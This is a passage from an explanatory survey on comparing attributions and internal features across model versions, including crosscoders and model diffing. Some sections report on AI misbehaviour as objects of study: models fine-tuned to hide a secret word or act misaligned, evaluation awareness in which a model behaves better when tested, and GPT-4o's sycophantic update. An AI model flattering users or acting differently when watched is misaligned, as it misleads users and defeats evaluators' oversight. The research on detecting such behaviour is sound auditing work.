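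The results are also a reason not to average the explanations of several runs before comparing versions. The average explanation fell between the two groups, where there were hardly any actual models. Comparing the runs in pairs avoids this problem.

For large models, even five training runs may cost too much. Bensmail suggests comparing several fine-tuning runs, or versions saved during training. But versions saved from one run share most of their training history, so they probably differ less than independent runs and give too low a noise floor.

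### Noise from the explainer

Some of the difference can come from the explainer itself. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested seven attribution methods on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. One of the methods, LIME, divides an image into segments and hides some of them at random. Its heatmaps often changed when only the random seed changed. Other settings had a larger effect on how well the heatmaps scored. In one test of whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction, changing the number of segments, which the user chooses, made the scores vary about 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

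A developer can measure an explainer's sampling noise by explaining the same model twice with different seeds. If the two results differ a lot, more samples per explanation usually help. Using the same seed for both versions removes some of the noise from the comparison, but the result may still depend on that seed, so it is safer to repeat the comparison with a few seeds.

Smoothing heatmaps to reduce noise can make different models look alike. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist small changes to the pixels. The structural similarity between their plain gradient heatmaps was 0.239. It rose to 0.377 when the researchers used Guided Backprop for the ordinary classifier and kept plain gradients for the other. SmoothGrad also raised the similarity, and the effect grew as it averaged over a larger number of noisy copies. The researchers smoothed only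 one classifier's heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show how much change smoothing would hide if a developer applied it to both versions.

An explainer can also miss a change in the model, as Guided Backprop did when Adebayo and colleagues damaged a network's weights. Before relying on an explainer, a developer can damage the weights in a copy of the old version and see whether the attributions change. If they don't, similar attributions for the old and new versions are little evidence that the two models work the same way.

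### Keeping explanations stable

A change in explanations between versions can harm people who acted on the earlier one. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an applicant who is denied a loan and told that the main reason was low income. The applicant finds better-paid work and applies again, but the lender has since updated the model, which now rejects the application mainly because of the credit score. The effect on the applicant is the same whether the change came from new data or only a new random seed, so even a change within the noise floor can do harm.

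Meyer and colleagues examined which training choices keep gradient explanations stable when a developer retrains a model on slightly different data. They first derived a limit on how far the model's parameters θ can move:

|θ₂ − θ₁| ≤ √(K · D / γ) + C

Here D is the distance between the old and new datasets, K measures how sensitive the old model is to small changes in its input, C is a small constant, and γ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term. A second result shows that the change in the explanations is at most the change in the parameters multiplied by how sensitive the gradients are to the parameters. This maximum is smaller for networks with smoother activation functions. The derivation assumes a simple loss with a single minimum, so it only suggests which choices should help.

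Experiments with small networks on three datasets mostly confirmed the predictions. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on health and economic data from before 2012 and retrained it on data that included later years. The average change in the gradients was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a little and 0.003 with more. Weight decay makes gradients smaller in general, which may explain part of this drop. But on loan data, stronger weight decay also made the lists of the most important features more stable, and those lists don't depend on the overall size of the gradients.

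The choice of explainer also had a large effect. The next table shows the results after the researchers added a little noise to the training data and retrained. "Features kept" is the average percentage of the top five features that stayed in the top five with the same sign. "Same list" is the percentage of people for whom all five features and their signs stayed the same.

| Explainer | Loans (23 features): features kept | Loans: same list | Income (6 features): features kept | Income: same list |
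|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 55 | 1 | 85 | 38 |
| SmoothGrad | 94 | 90 | 98 | 94 |
| LIME | 66 | 7 | 97 | 84 |
| SHAP | 70 | 9 | 84 | 32 |

With SHAP, loan applicants kept 70% of their top five reasons on average, but only 9% kept all five. Both training runs started from the same random parameters, because earlier work had found that attributions vary with the seed. Ordinary retraining uses a new seed, so the lists would probably change more. SmoothGrad was by far the most stable explainer, but given Bansal and colleagues' results, some of this stability may come from smoothing away real differences between the models.

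Meyer and colleagues advise developers to use the strongest weight decay that doesn't reduce accuracy, choose a smooth activation function, and fine-tune instead of training from scratch. On the health data, the parameters moved less than half as far with fine-tuning as with training from scratch (1.53 versus 3.50), though the gradients changed only slightly less (0.122 versus 0.150).

### Training a new version to match the old explanations

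A developer can also ask for stable explanations directly in the training objective. Matsuno (2024), in *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method*, proposes a metric called BCX and a matching training method, BCXR. BCX is the average agreement between the two versions' attributions over the inputs that both versions predict correctly:

BCX = Σ agreement(e_old, e_new) / (number of inputs that both get right)

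where the sum covers the same inputs. Agreement can be the top-k overlap, or a stricter version that also requires each feature to keep its sign, its rank or both. Matsuno leaves out the inputs that either version gets wrong, because there is little point in matching the explanation of a wrong prediction.

BCXR adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · explanation penalty

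Training can't use top-k overlap itself as the penalty, because the overlap jumps when two features swap places and is otherwise flat. Matsuno replaces it with

(1/k) · Σ max(0, m − |e_i| + ε), summed over the old version's top k features

where e_i is the new score of feature i, m is the largest new score, ignoring signs, among the other features, and ε is a small constant. Suppose that the old top two features were income and credit score, and that the new scores are 4 for income, 1 for credit score and 3 for debt. Income is above debt and adds nothing to the penalty. Credit score is 2 below debt, so the penalty is about 2/2 = 1, and training will try to raise credit score or lower debt. A simpler variant penalises the distance between the two lists of scores.

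Matsuno tested the method on eight datasets with between 6 and 300 features, using small neural networks. The old version learned from 200 examples and the new one from 1,000, including the first 200. BCXR made the attributions more similar than ordinary retraining did, and generally achieved better combinations of accuracy and agreement than two methods designed to keep predictions compatible.

The penalty's effect on accuracy depends on λ. With λ = 100 on the smallest dataset, the new version's error was often higher than the old version's, which defeats the purpose of the update. Matsuno recommends values between 1 and 10. On the two datasets with the most features, the penalty both lowered the error and improved the agreement. This may be because 1,000 examples are few for 123 or 300 features, so staying close to the old explanations acted as regularisation. A developer with much more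 data might not see the same benefit.

Matsuno averaged the results over 30 repetitions but did not measure how closely the attributions agree between reruns of the same version, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement after ordinary retraining came from the new data.

### When the explanation should change

Stability is the wrong goal if the old version relied on a shortcut. For example, the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph could be repaired to rely on the horse instead. Both versions would correctly classify horse photographs that have the tag, so BCX would include these photographs and give the repair a low score. BCXR would train the new version to keep relying on the tag. Matsuno notes that matching the old version may also make no sense if the data have changed severely since its training.

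The stability methods that Meyer and colleagues recommend have the same weakness, because they keep the new version close to the old one. Fine-tuning a version that relies heavily on a shortcut may leave much of that reliance in place.

A developer can deal with this by writing down the expected changes before retraining. For the horse classifier, the share of the heatmap on the tag should fall sharply for tagged photographs, while heatmaps for untagged photographs should change no more than the noise floor. An unexpected change may mean the model has learned a new shortcut. If part of the model is sound, the developer could apply a penalty like Matsuno's only to the inputs or features that the repair shouldn't affect, although Matsuno did not test this.

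Even an expected change in the attributions is only partial evidence that the repair worked, as Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments with explanation penalties showed. If the explainer's fidelity differs between the versions, that difference may itself change the attributions. Comparing two separately computed explanations may also fail to show what changed inside the model. The developer should measure fidelity for both versions and test the behaviour directly, for example by removing the tag. For the loan model, the developer can take applications that the old version rejected for low income, raise the income, and count how many the new version approves.

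### Keeping records

Developers can compare attributions between versions later only if they have a record of how each explanation was produced. For every model version, they need the code, training data, hyper-parameters and random seed. For every explanation, they need the explainer and its software version, its settings and seed, the baseline, the inputs and the output being explained. They should keep the attribution scores as well as the heatmaps, because software may rescale each heatmap's colours separately and so hide a change in attribution strength.

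Tools have long been able to automate part of this for predictions. *Track Xplorer* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018) describes a system that a team of 14 used while developing classifiers for the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. The developers kept their code in git, which records changes to software. When the system detected a new version of a classifier, it ran the classifier on the sensor data and stored the predictions with the version's details. A window listed the code changes ("commits") behind each version.

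The team could then display the predictions of two versions as bars along the same timeline, next to a video of the patient, and subtract one from the other to see where they differed. The system also computed the intersection over union of the bars. Cavallo and Demiralp report that updates did not always improve a classifier, and that the record helped the team decide which changes to undo. Track Xplorer compares predictions, but a developer could store attributions in the same way, so that each new commit produces a comparison with the previous version.

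Someone still has to judge whether a change found by an automatic comparison makes sense. Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications*, add this step to the development process for factory software. Before each release, process experts review explanations of the trained model to check that it has learned only relevant relationships. In a paper mill, for example, a vibration analyst might notice that one sensor contributes far too much to a prediction, or nothing at all. After release, machine operators see explanations alongside the model's recommendations, and their feedback can start another round of training. A reviewer who also saw the previous version's explanations and the noise floor could tell a new problem from an old one.

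### Drift in the data and changes of model

Attributions can also change while the model stays the same, because the inputs change. Faubel and colleagues call this data drift, and give the example of a factory that switches raw material suppliers. They distinguish it from concept drift, in which the relationship the model has learned no longer holds, for instance because a pump has worn down.

Some monitoring methods use explanations to detect drift, though in 2023 Faubel and colleagues reported that only some of the major cloud providers included explanation functions in their tools for running models. An attribution-drift monitor computes the average importance of each feature on recent inputs, compares it with the averages on reference data such as the training set, and raises an alert if the difference or the change in ranking is too large. An alert doesn't mean that the model has changed,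 because the monitor uses the same model on both sets of inputs. A comparison of versions instead computes attributions for both models on the same inputs.

When a lender introduces a new version at the same time as the applicants change, the two effects mix. The lender can separate them by running both versions on both sets of applicants. In this invented example, the numbers are the average share of the attribution that falls on the credit score:

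| | Last year's applicants | This year's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 35% |
| New version | 25% | 40% |

A dashboard limited to the deployed version would show a rise from 20% to 40%. The old version's figure would have risen to 35% on this year's applicants, so 15 points of the rise come from the applicants and 5 from the new version. The lender would compare the 5 points with the noise floor. In this table, the new version has the same effect in both years. If the effect differed, the lender would have to report it separately for each year.

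Attribution monitors can miss concept drift. If a factory pump wears down and the same sensor readings now indicate a different condition, an unchanged model will still produce the same predictions and attributions. To notice the problem, the factory has to compare the predictions with what happens to the pump.

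## Explaining what changed between two versions

Subtracting one version's attributions from another's shows which features the model now relies on more or less, but not whether the update caused this difference or whether the difference affects the model's behaviour. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should explain how a particular update turned one version into another that behaves differently.

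They start from a behaviour and a score B for it, such as the percentage of urgent medical questions to which a chatbot responds by recommending immediate care. A behavioural shift is a change in B that exceeds a threshold ε:

|B(M_post) − B(M_pre)| > ε

where M_pre is the version before the update and M_post the version after it. In their example, the percentage is 85 at first, 90 after one update and 20 after another. With a threshold of 10 points, the rise from 85 to 90 needs no explanation, but the fall from 90 to 20 does.

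A comparative explainer Φ then produces an explanation from three inputs:

e = Φ(M_pre, M_post, I)

where I is the intervention, for instance fine-tuning on a new dataset. An ordinary attribution method takes one model at a time, so a developer who runs it twice and compares the results has left out the intervention.

Ciaperoni and colleagues list ten requirements for such explanations. Some are familiar from comparing attributions, such as using the same inputs for both versions and checking that the result doesn't depend on the random seed. Three others matter most for repairing a model:

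- **A placebo control.** The developer trains a third version in the same way on data that shouldn't cause the shift. If a difference also appears in this version, it is probably a side effect of training in general.
- **A causal test.** The developer alters the suspected part of the model and checks whether the behaviour changes too.
- **A lever for repair.** The explanation should identify something the developer can adjust to reverse the shift without disturbing the model's other behaviour.

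### A placebo and a patch

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrated these requirements with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. For the placebo, they fine-tuned the same model on correct medical advice. They gave each version 93 descriptions of urgent cases and searched the replies for phrases that recommend urgent care.

To find where the versions differed, they compared the activations layer by layer. The largest difference was in layer 22 of 24. They then used activation patching, which replaces one model's activations in a layer with another model's while it writes its reply:

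| Model | Replies recommending urgent care (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0 |
| Trained on bad advice | 10.8 |
| Placebo, trained on correct advice | 36.6 |
| Trained on bad advice, layer 22 patched from the original | 22.6 |
| Trained on bad advice, layer 3 patched from the original | 7.5 |
| Original, layer 22 patched from the bad-advice version | 10.8 |

The placebo's rise of 7.5 points could be due to chance, but its rate clearly didn't fall, so medical fine-tuning in general doesn't explain why the bad-advice version recommends urgent care less often.

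Patching shows that the change is present by layer 22, but not where it arose, as the table might suggest. It may have developed gradually in earlier layers. Layer 22 is close to the output, so its activations already reflect most of what those layers have computed, and replacing them makes a model behave much like the one that supplied them. The original fell to exactly the bad-advice version's rate when patched from that version, and the placebo fell to 28.0%, almost the original's rate, when patched from the original.

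Choosing a layer was harder in the three larger models that Ciaperoni and colleagues tested. Their similarity measure selected the last layer, where patching trivially reproduces the other model's replies. They adjusted the measure, but in two of the three models they still had to reject the layer it selected.

The attributions show why a developer should look at both versions. For a question about a mild headache, the attribution for the bad-advice version alone ranked "headache" highest. Subtracting the original version's attribution showed that "mild" had gained the most, in all three fine-tuning runs with different seeds. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on both versions. Eight of the 20 features that changed most had become weaker, and none of these eight was among the 20 most active features in the new version, so a developer who examined only the new version would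 have missed what the update suppressed.

To change the new version's behaviour, the researchers trained a probe to tell the two versions' replies apart and steered the new version away from the probe's direction. This moved the replies towards safer advice. They also ranked the training examples by how closely their gradients matched that of a bad reply. The top example attributed shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, which can be signs of a heart attack, to anxiety or muscle strain. A developer could remove such examples and retrain.

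A second placebo test shows how easily a comparison of two versions can mislead. The researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent case. This made an original Llama model recommend urgent care significantly more often, but had almost no effect on a version trained on bad advice. A placebo version trained on creative writing didn't respond significantly either, so the comparison doesn't establish that the bad advice taught the model to ignore warnings. The placebo evidence is thin, because the placebo's rate rose by about 4 points, and its confidence interval (−4 to 13 points) overlaps heavily with the original's (2 to 17).

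Ciaperoni and colleagues collect their findings in a "transition report", which a company could use to decide whether to release an update. The report lists the evidence for each claim and what remains unknown, such as when during fine-tuning the shift began. However, they created the shift themselves, so they knew what to measure. A developer who has just retrained a model may first have to discover what changed.

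### Rules for where two classifiers disagree

For classifiers that work with tables of data, a developer can start with the cases on which the two versions give different answers. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, describe DeltaXplainer, which summarises these cases as rules:

1. Pool the training data of the old version f and the new version g.
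2. Run both versions on every example x. Label the example 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label from the example's features.
4. Turn each branch of the tree that predicts disagreement into a rule.

The method needs only the two versions' predictions, so it works with any type of classifier. The developer sets the minimum number of examples per branch, and raising it produces fewer, broader rules.

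In one test, Rida and colleagues trained two versions of a loan model on synthetic data, and shifted the applicants' ages, salaries and education levels before training the second. DeltaXplainer produced four rules. One of them covered 2% of the examples:

salary > 170,825 and education level > 9.17 and age ≤ 129.62

The impossible age comes from the artificial shift. All four rules applied only to salaries above 170,825, so a lender would know which applicants to examine first. The rules don't show which version is right about these applicants or why their predictions differ.

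The next table shows results on a real electricity-price dataset, where each rule had to cover at least 1% of the examples. Precision is the share of flagged cases on which the versions disagreed, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules flagged.

| Change to the later data | Number of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in several features | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
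| Feature values shuffled | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Slight noise | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

DeltaXplainer's rules described an abrupt change well but missed three quarters of the disagreements that slight noise caused. Allowing very small branches raised recall in the noise test only to 0.39 and produced about 62 rules. The 95% accuracy in the noise test hides this weakness, because the figures imply that the versions disagreed on only about 5% of cases, and predicting agreement everywhere would have scored about the same. A small, targeted repair may also change few predictions, so DeltaXplainer could miss many of its effects.

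The rules must also use features that people can understand, such as salary. A language model's inputs are tokens, and a rule about the fortieth token of a prompt would be useless, so researchers have looked for understandable features inside the two models.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined how well it works on two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one from before chat training and one from after.

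The old and new versions read the same text, and the crosscoder receives their activations at the same layer, h_old and h_new. An encoder turns this pair into one list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero. Two decoders then reconstruct the activations from the same list:

ĥ_old = Σ f_j · d_j,old + b_old

ĥ_new = Σ f_j · d_j,new + b_new

Here d_j,old and d_j,new are the directions that represent feature j in each version, and b_old and b_new are constants. A feature always has the same strength for both versions, but its directions can differ. In the original design, training minimises

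|h_old − ĥ_old|² + |h_new − ĥ_new|² + λ · Σ f_j · (|d_j,old| + |d_j,new|)

The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The third, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive.

If only the new version uses a concept, d_j,old doesn't help to reconstruct anything, and training shrinks it towards zero. The lengths of the two directions, called the decoder norms, should therefore show which version a feature belongs to. A common measure is

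R_j = |d_j,old| / (|d_j,old| + |d_j,new|)

Here are three invented features:

| Feature | Norm in old version | Norm in new version | R | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Refusing a request | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.025 | New version only |
| Unfinished web page | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | Old version only |

A developer can then ignore thousands of shared features and read the texts that activate the few specific ones.

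### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found that many features that seemed to belong only to the chat version were also present in the old one. Two effects of the L1 penalty make these shared features look exclusive to the chat version.

In **complete shrinkage**, the penalty removes a small but real contribution. Suppose that a concept contributes a to a version's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs this contribution as c. For a feature considered by itself, training minimises

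(a − c)² + λ · c

The best choice is c = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes a = 4 to the new version gets c = 3.5 there. If it contributes a = 0.4 to the old version, it gets c = 0 there. The decoder norms then make it look as if fine-tuning created the concept, although the old version already used it at a tenth of the strength.

In **latent decoupling**, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two versions. ("Latent" is another word for a feature of an autoencoder.) Suppose the concept has strength 2 and both directions have length 1. One shared feature adds 2 · (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, and two separate features add the same amount, 2 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 4. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and when the crosscoder uses separate ones, the new version's feature looks like a new concept.

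To detect both mistakes, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For each supposedly new feature, they look for the number β that minimises

Σ |β · f_j · d_j,new − y|²

where y is either the part of a version's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct or the part that it did reconstruct. They calculate β for both versions and divide the old version's value by the new version's. For a truly new feature, the ratio should be low. A high ratio for the unreconstructed part indicates complete shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructed part indicates latent decoupling.

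The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat version, but most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n · k largest values of

f_j · (|d_j,old| + |d_j,new|)

and sets the rest to zero. Since nothing penalises the length of a direction, small contributions have no reason to shrink to zero. Splitting a concept is also wasteful, because two features use up two of the limited places.

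The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as specific to the chat version, but most of them passed the test. Its 3,176 most chat-specific features also included more genuine ones than the original crosscoder's top 3,176. Some of these features were active when a user stated something false or asked the model a personal question, and several corresponded to different reasons for refusing a request.

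A developer who mistakes a concept that both versions have for a new one may choose the wrong fix. Removing the responsible fine-tuning data might remove an unwanted concept that fine-tuning created. But if fine-tuning only strengthened the concept, a model retrained without those data will still contain it, and later training could strengthen it again.

### When two versions are very similar

BatchTopK makes the features specific to one version more trustworthy, but the crosscoder may not find any. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) investigated what SimPO, a method of training on preferences between replies, had changed in the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it. A direct comparison of the two versions found no feature that clearly belonged to only one.

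Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each version with their shared base model. They found 113 features specific to the ordinary chat version and 92 specific to the SimPO version, and had a language model sort them into categories. They report that SimPO increased the share of safety features by 32.8% and of linguistic features by 43.8%. But the underlying percentages fit counts of 18 safety features out of 112 for the ordinary version and 19 out of 89 for SimPO. For linguistic features, the counts would be 7 and 8. Differences of one feature could easily come from chance or from how the language model sorted the features. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish that these features caused any difference in performance.

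Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing, creates the same difficulty. Suppose a common feature contributes 5 to the activations for one token in ten, and fine-tuning adds a feature that contributes 0.1 for one token in a thousand. Ignoring the common feature would add 25 · 0.1 = 2.5 to the average squared error, while ignoring the new one would add only 0.01 · 0.001 = 0.00001. A crosscoder with a limited number of active features will therefore represent the common one.

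Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two activations, Δ = h_new − h_old. A feature that contributes equally to both versions drops out of this difference. The method makes three changes:

- **Reserved features.** The developer sets aside 20% of the features for shared concepts and the other 80% for differences. Each group has its own limit on how many features can be active at once, so the shared features can't take every place.
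- **A delta loss.** Training adds the term |Δ − Σ f_j · (d_j,new − d_j,old)|², where the sum covers only the features set aside for differences.
- **Contrasting texts.** Each version answers 100,000 general prompts, and both versions then read all the answers. This makes differences in behaviour more common in the training data.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with between one and nine billion parameters. Narrow fine-tuning had given each model a known behaviour, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or showing emergent misalignment. For each model, the researchers took the three difference features with the most lopsided decoder norms and used them to steer the model on unrelated prompts. They report that these features reliably controlled the planted behaviours. One model had picked up a hidden preference from training on sequences of numbers, and one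 of its features was active on both cats and numbers.

These results show that a crosscoder can find small changes, but they don't show how often it raises false alarms. The researchers examined only three features per model, and they knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature matched. They also included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, although they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

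The conference abstract for *Delta-Crosscoder* states that the method substantially outperforms the baselines. The fuller paper says it outperforms methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matches a simpler method that uses activation differences.

### Comparing models with different architectures

An update may replace the whole architecture, for example with a network that has more entries in each activation. A developer then can't subtract the old activations from the new ones, but a crosscoder still works because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use a crosscoder to compare models with different architectures.

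They developed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides its features into three groups: those for model A, those for model B and those for both. The loss is roughly

|h_A − ĥ_A|² + |h_B − ĥ_B|²

where only A's own features and the shared ones may contribute to ĥ_A, and only B's own features and the shared ones to ĥ_B. The decoder norm of an A feature in model B is therefore exactly zero. This doesn't guarantee that model B lacks the concept, since training can place a shared concept in the wrong group.

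Jiralerspong and Bricken measured such mistakes on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The DFC found more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts. In most settings, it also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts assigned to one model, while others matched no concept. The researchers accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

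They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. They tested the features they found by steering:

| Feature | Model | When weakened | When strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen and DeepSeek | The model discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre more openly | Strongly pro-government statements |
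| American exceptionalism | Llama | No notable effect | Claims that the United States is superior |
| Refusal on copyright grounds | GPT-OSS | The model tries to write out copyrighted text | The model refuses to give a sandwich recipe |

The American exceptionalism result is the weakest. Strengthening the feature shows that Llama can produce such claims, but weakening it had no notable effect, so there is little evidence that the feature shapes Llama's ordinary answers.

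To check whether the features were specific to one model, the researchers trained a simple linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used this map to transfer each feature to the other model, then steered both models with the feature. A language model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted this rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. DFC features more often reached the maximum of 5, while many features from the ordinary crosscoder scored 1. But the researchers had first removed features that were inactive, hard to interpret or ineffective for steering, so the scores don't show how many of all the flagged features were false alarms.

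The number of candidates is a practical problem. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes thousands of candidate features, perhaps only a small fraction of which correspond to meaningful risks. If a person needed five minutes for each, checking 3,000 would take 250 hours. Language models can do some of this work. The main findings were fairly repeatable. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five attempts and the American exceptionalism feature in four.

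### Simpler ways to find a difference

A developer should compare these tools with cheaper ones. When the two versions have the same architecture, the simplest internal method is to run both on the same texts and average the difference in their activations:

v = mean(h_new − h_old)

The result is a single direction, which the developer can interpret or use for steering. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that narrow fine-tuning changes activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject of the training data.

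Kassem and colleagues matched this method but did not beat it. They point out that their own method doesn't need a language-model agent to investigate the results. A crosscoder also separates changes into different features, whereas an average mixes them. If an update makes a model more polite and worse at arithmetic, v will contain both changes. Changes can also cancel out in an average if they point in opposite directions for different kinds of text.

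If narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that simple tools can detect, the ten models used to test Delta-Crosscoder may be easier cases than a typical update, which trains a model on many kinds of data at once. A method that succeeds on them could still fail on an ordinary release.

A developer can also ignore the internals and compare what the two versions write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two methods. In the first, a language model proposes hypotheses about how the replies differ. The second is a modified version of a method by Jiang and colleagues, in which Llama 3.3 70B reads the replies and a sparse autoencoder shows which features they activate in Llama. The features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of replies become the basis for hypotheses. The paper concludes that the first, simpler method is competitive.

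Neither approach needs the compared models' activations, so both work for models available only through an online service. But both depend on the prompts. If a new version behaves badly only when a user mentions a particular law, and no prompt mentions it, its replies will look normal. A crosscoder depends on its texts too, but it might detect a change in how a model represents a subject before that change is visible in the replies.

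A sensible order is to compare replies first, then look at average activation differences, and train a crosscoder only if the developer suspects a change that these methods could miss. The developer can test a hypothesis from any of these methods with a placebo version and by steering.

### What developers have done with the comparisons

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how behaviour linked to evaluation awareness emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analysis is in the model's 2025 system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's tests and risks. A model is evaluation-aware if it recognises that someone is testing it. Such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, which makes the results less reliable. Comparing versions saved at different stages of training can show when the awareness began to grow,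 and therefore which stage to examine.

This is a use of model diffing to monitor a commercial model, but Jiralerspong and Bricken don't describe a repair that resulted from it. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the DFC to the most advanced ("frontier") models. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature by comparing GPT-4o with misaligned versions that the researchers had fine-tuned for the study.

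The best-known example in favor of making such comparisons before a release is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the problem before the update reached the public, and Anthropic's article calls this possible. Neither publication reports a test, and outsiders can't run one because they don't have the two versions' activations.

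The DFC might not have caught it. Chat models already flatter users to some extent, so the update probably strengthened an existing tendency. A feature for flattery would then belong in the shared group, while the DFC is designed to flag features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken's results fit this concern. They took a persona vector for sycophancy from Llama, translated it using only the shared features, and used the result to make Qwen sycophantic. None of the crosscoder's 131,072 features closely matched the original vector (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). Several features together could represent sycophancy, but that would be harder for a developer to notice when looking through a list.

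The two versions of GPT-4o were probably also much more alike than Llama and Qwen. When Boughorbel and colleagues directly compared two similar chat models, they found no version-specific features. The method from OpenAI's misalignment study might work better here. It ranks features by how much their average strength rose, so it can detect an existing concept that has become stronger. Somebody would still have to recognise a flattery feature among many harmless changes, such as a new tone or formatting style.

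Comparing the two versions' replies might have been enough, because sycophancy is visible in what a model writes. A language model could read both versions' feedback on the same weak business plans and notice that one version praised them more. In AuditBench, where flattering users was one of the hidden behaviours, the tools that collected many varied replies helped investigators more than sparse autoencoders did.

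OpenAI could test the claim with the two versions of GPT-4o. One group of investigators would receive the features that changed most, and another would receive both versions' replies to the same general prompts. Neither group should know about the sycophancy, so the investigators, whether human or AI, would have to be ones who don't recognise the case. Both groups should also examine an earlier update that caused no complaints, as a control. If they reported serious problems in that update just as often, finding sycophancy in the April update would be much less impressive.

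## Testing whether explanations make the repaired model better

To find out whether explanations improve a repair, researchers have to compare two repairs that take the same effort, one with explanations and one without. If P is the repaired model's performance, the value of the explanations is

P(repair with explanations) − P(repair with the same effort but no explanations)

Most of the studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey instead compared a model before and after its repair. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of test cases right. One team spends a day labelling more examples, retrains the classifier and reaches 84%. Another team spends a day labelling with the help of explanations and reaches 85%. The explanations added only 1 point, since labelling alone would have added 4, but a before-and-after comparison would make them appear to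 have added 5.

"The same effort" can mean the same number of hours or labels, or the same amount of money, and the choice can change which method performs better. The measure should also cover the whole repair. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguish the effort of generating the explanations, the time people spend giving feedback, and the effort of updating the model. None of the 15 studies in their survey considered all three.

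### The arms of a fair trial

A trial with two groups can show that explanations helped, but not why. Five groups, or arms, can separate the main reasons. The accuracies below are invented and continue the example:

| Arm | What people receive | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | Nothing, since nobody gives feedback | 80% |
| Feedback without explanations | Examples and the model's predictions | 84% |
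| Sham explanations | The same, with random words highlighted | 84.5% |
| Real explanations | The same, with the important words highlighted | 85% |
| Bug disclosed | A plain description of the fault | 91% |

The explanations raised the score by 1 point, from 84% to 85%. Random highlighting raised it by half a point, so only half of the gain came from the explanations' content. In the last arm, knowing the fault raised the score by 7 points, so the explanations delivered a seventh of the gain that a perfect diagnosis could have.

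People in the second and fourth arms must be able to give the same kinds of feedback. If only people in the fourth arm can cross out words, the trial measures the effect of crossing out words as well as the effect of explanations.

The sham arm is useful because random explanations can have a large effect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people used a model's predictions to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps of the important words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps of random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so the intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or follow the model more often. These people were making decisions rather than repairing a model, but the same thing could happen in a repair.

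Small effects also need large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two arms at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 16 · σ² / δ²

participants per arm, where σ is the standard deviation of the results within an arm. If the repaired models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, a 5-point difference needs about 16 people per arm, and a 1-point difference needs about 400.

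### EluciDebug: words or labels

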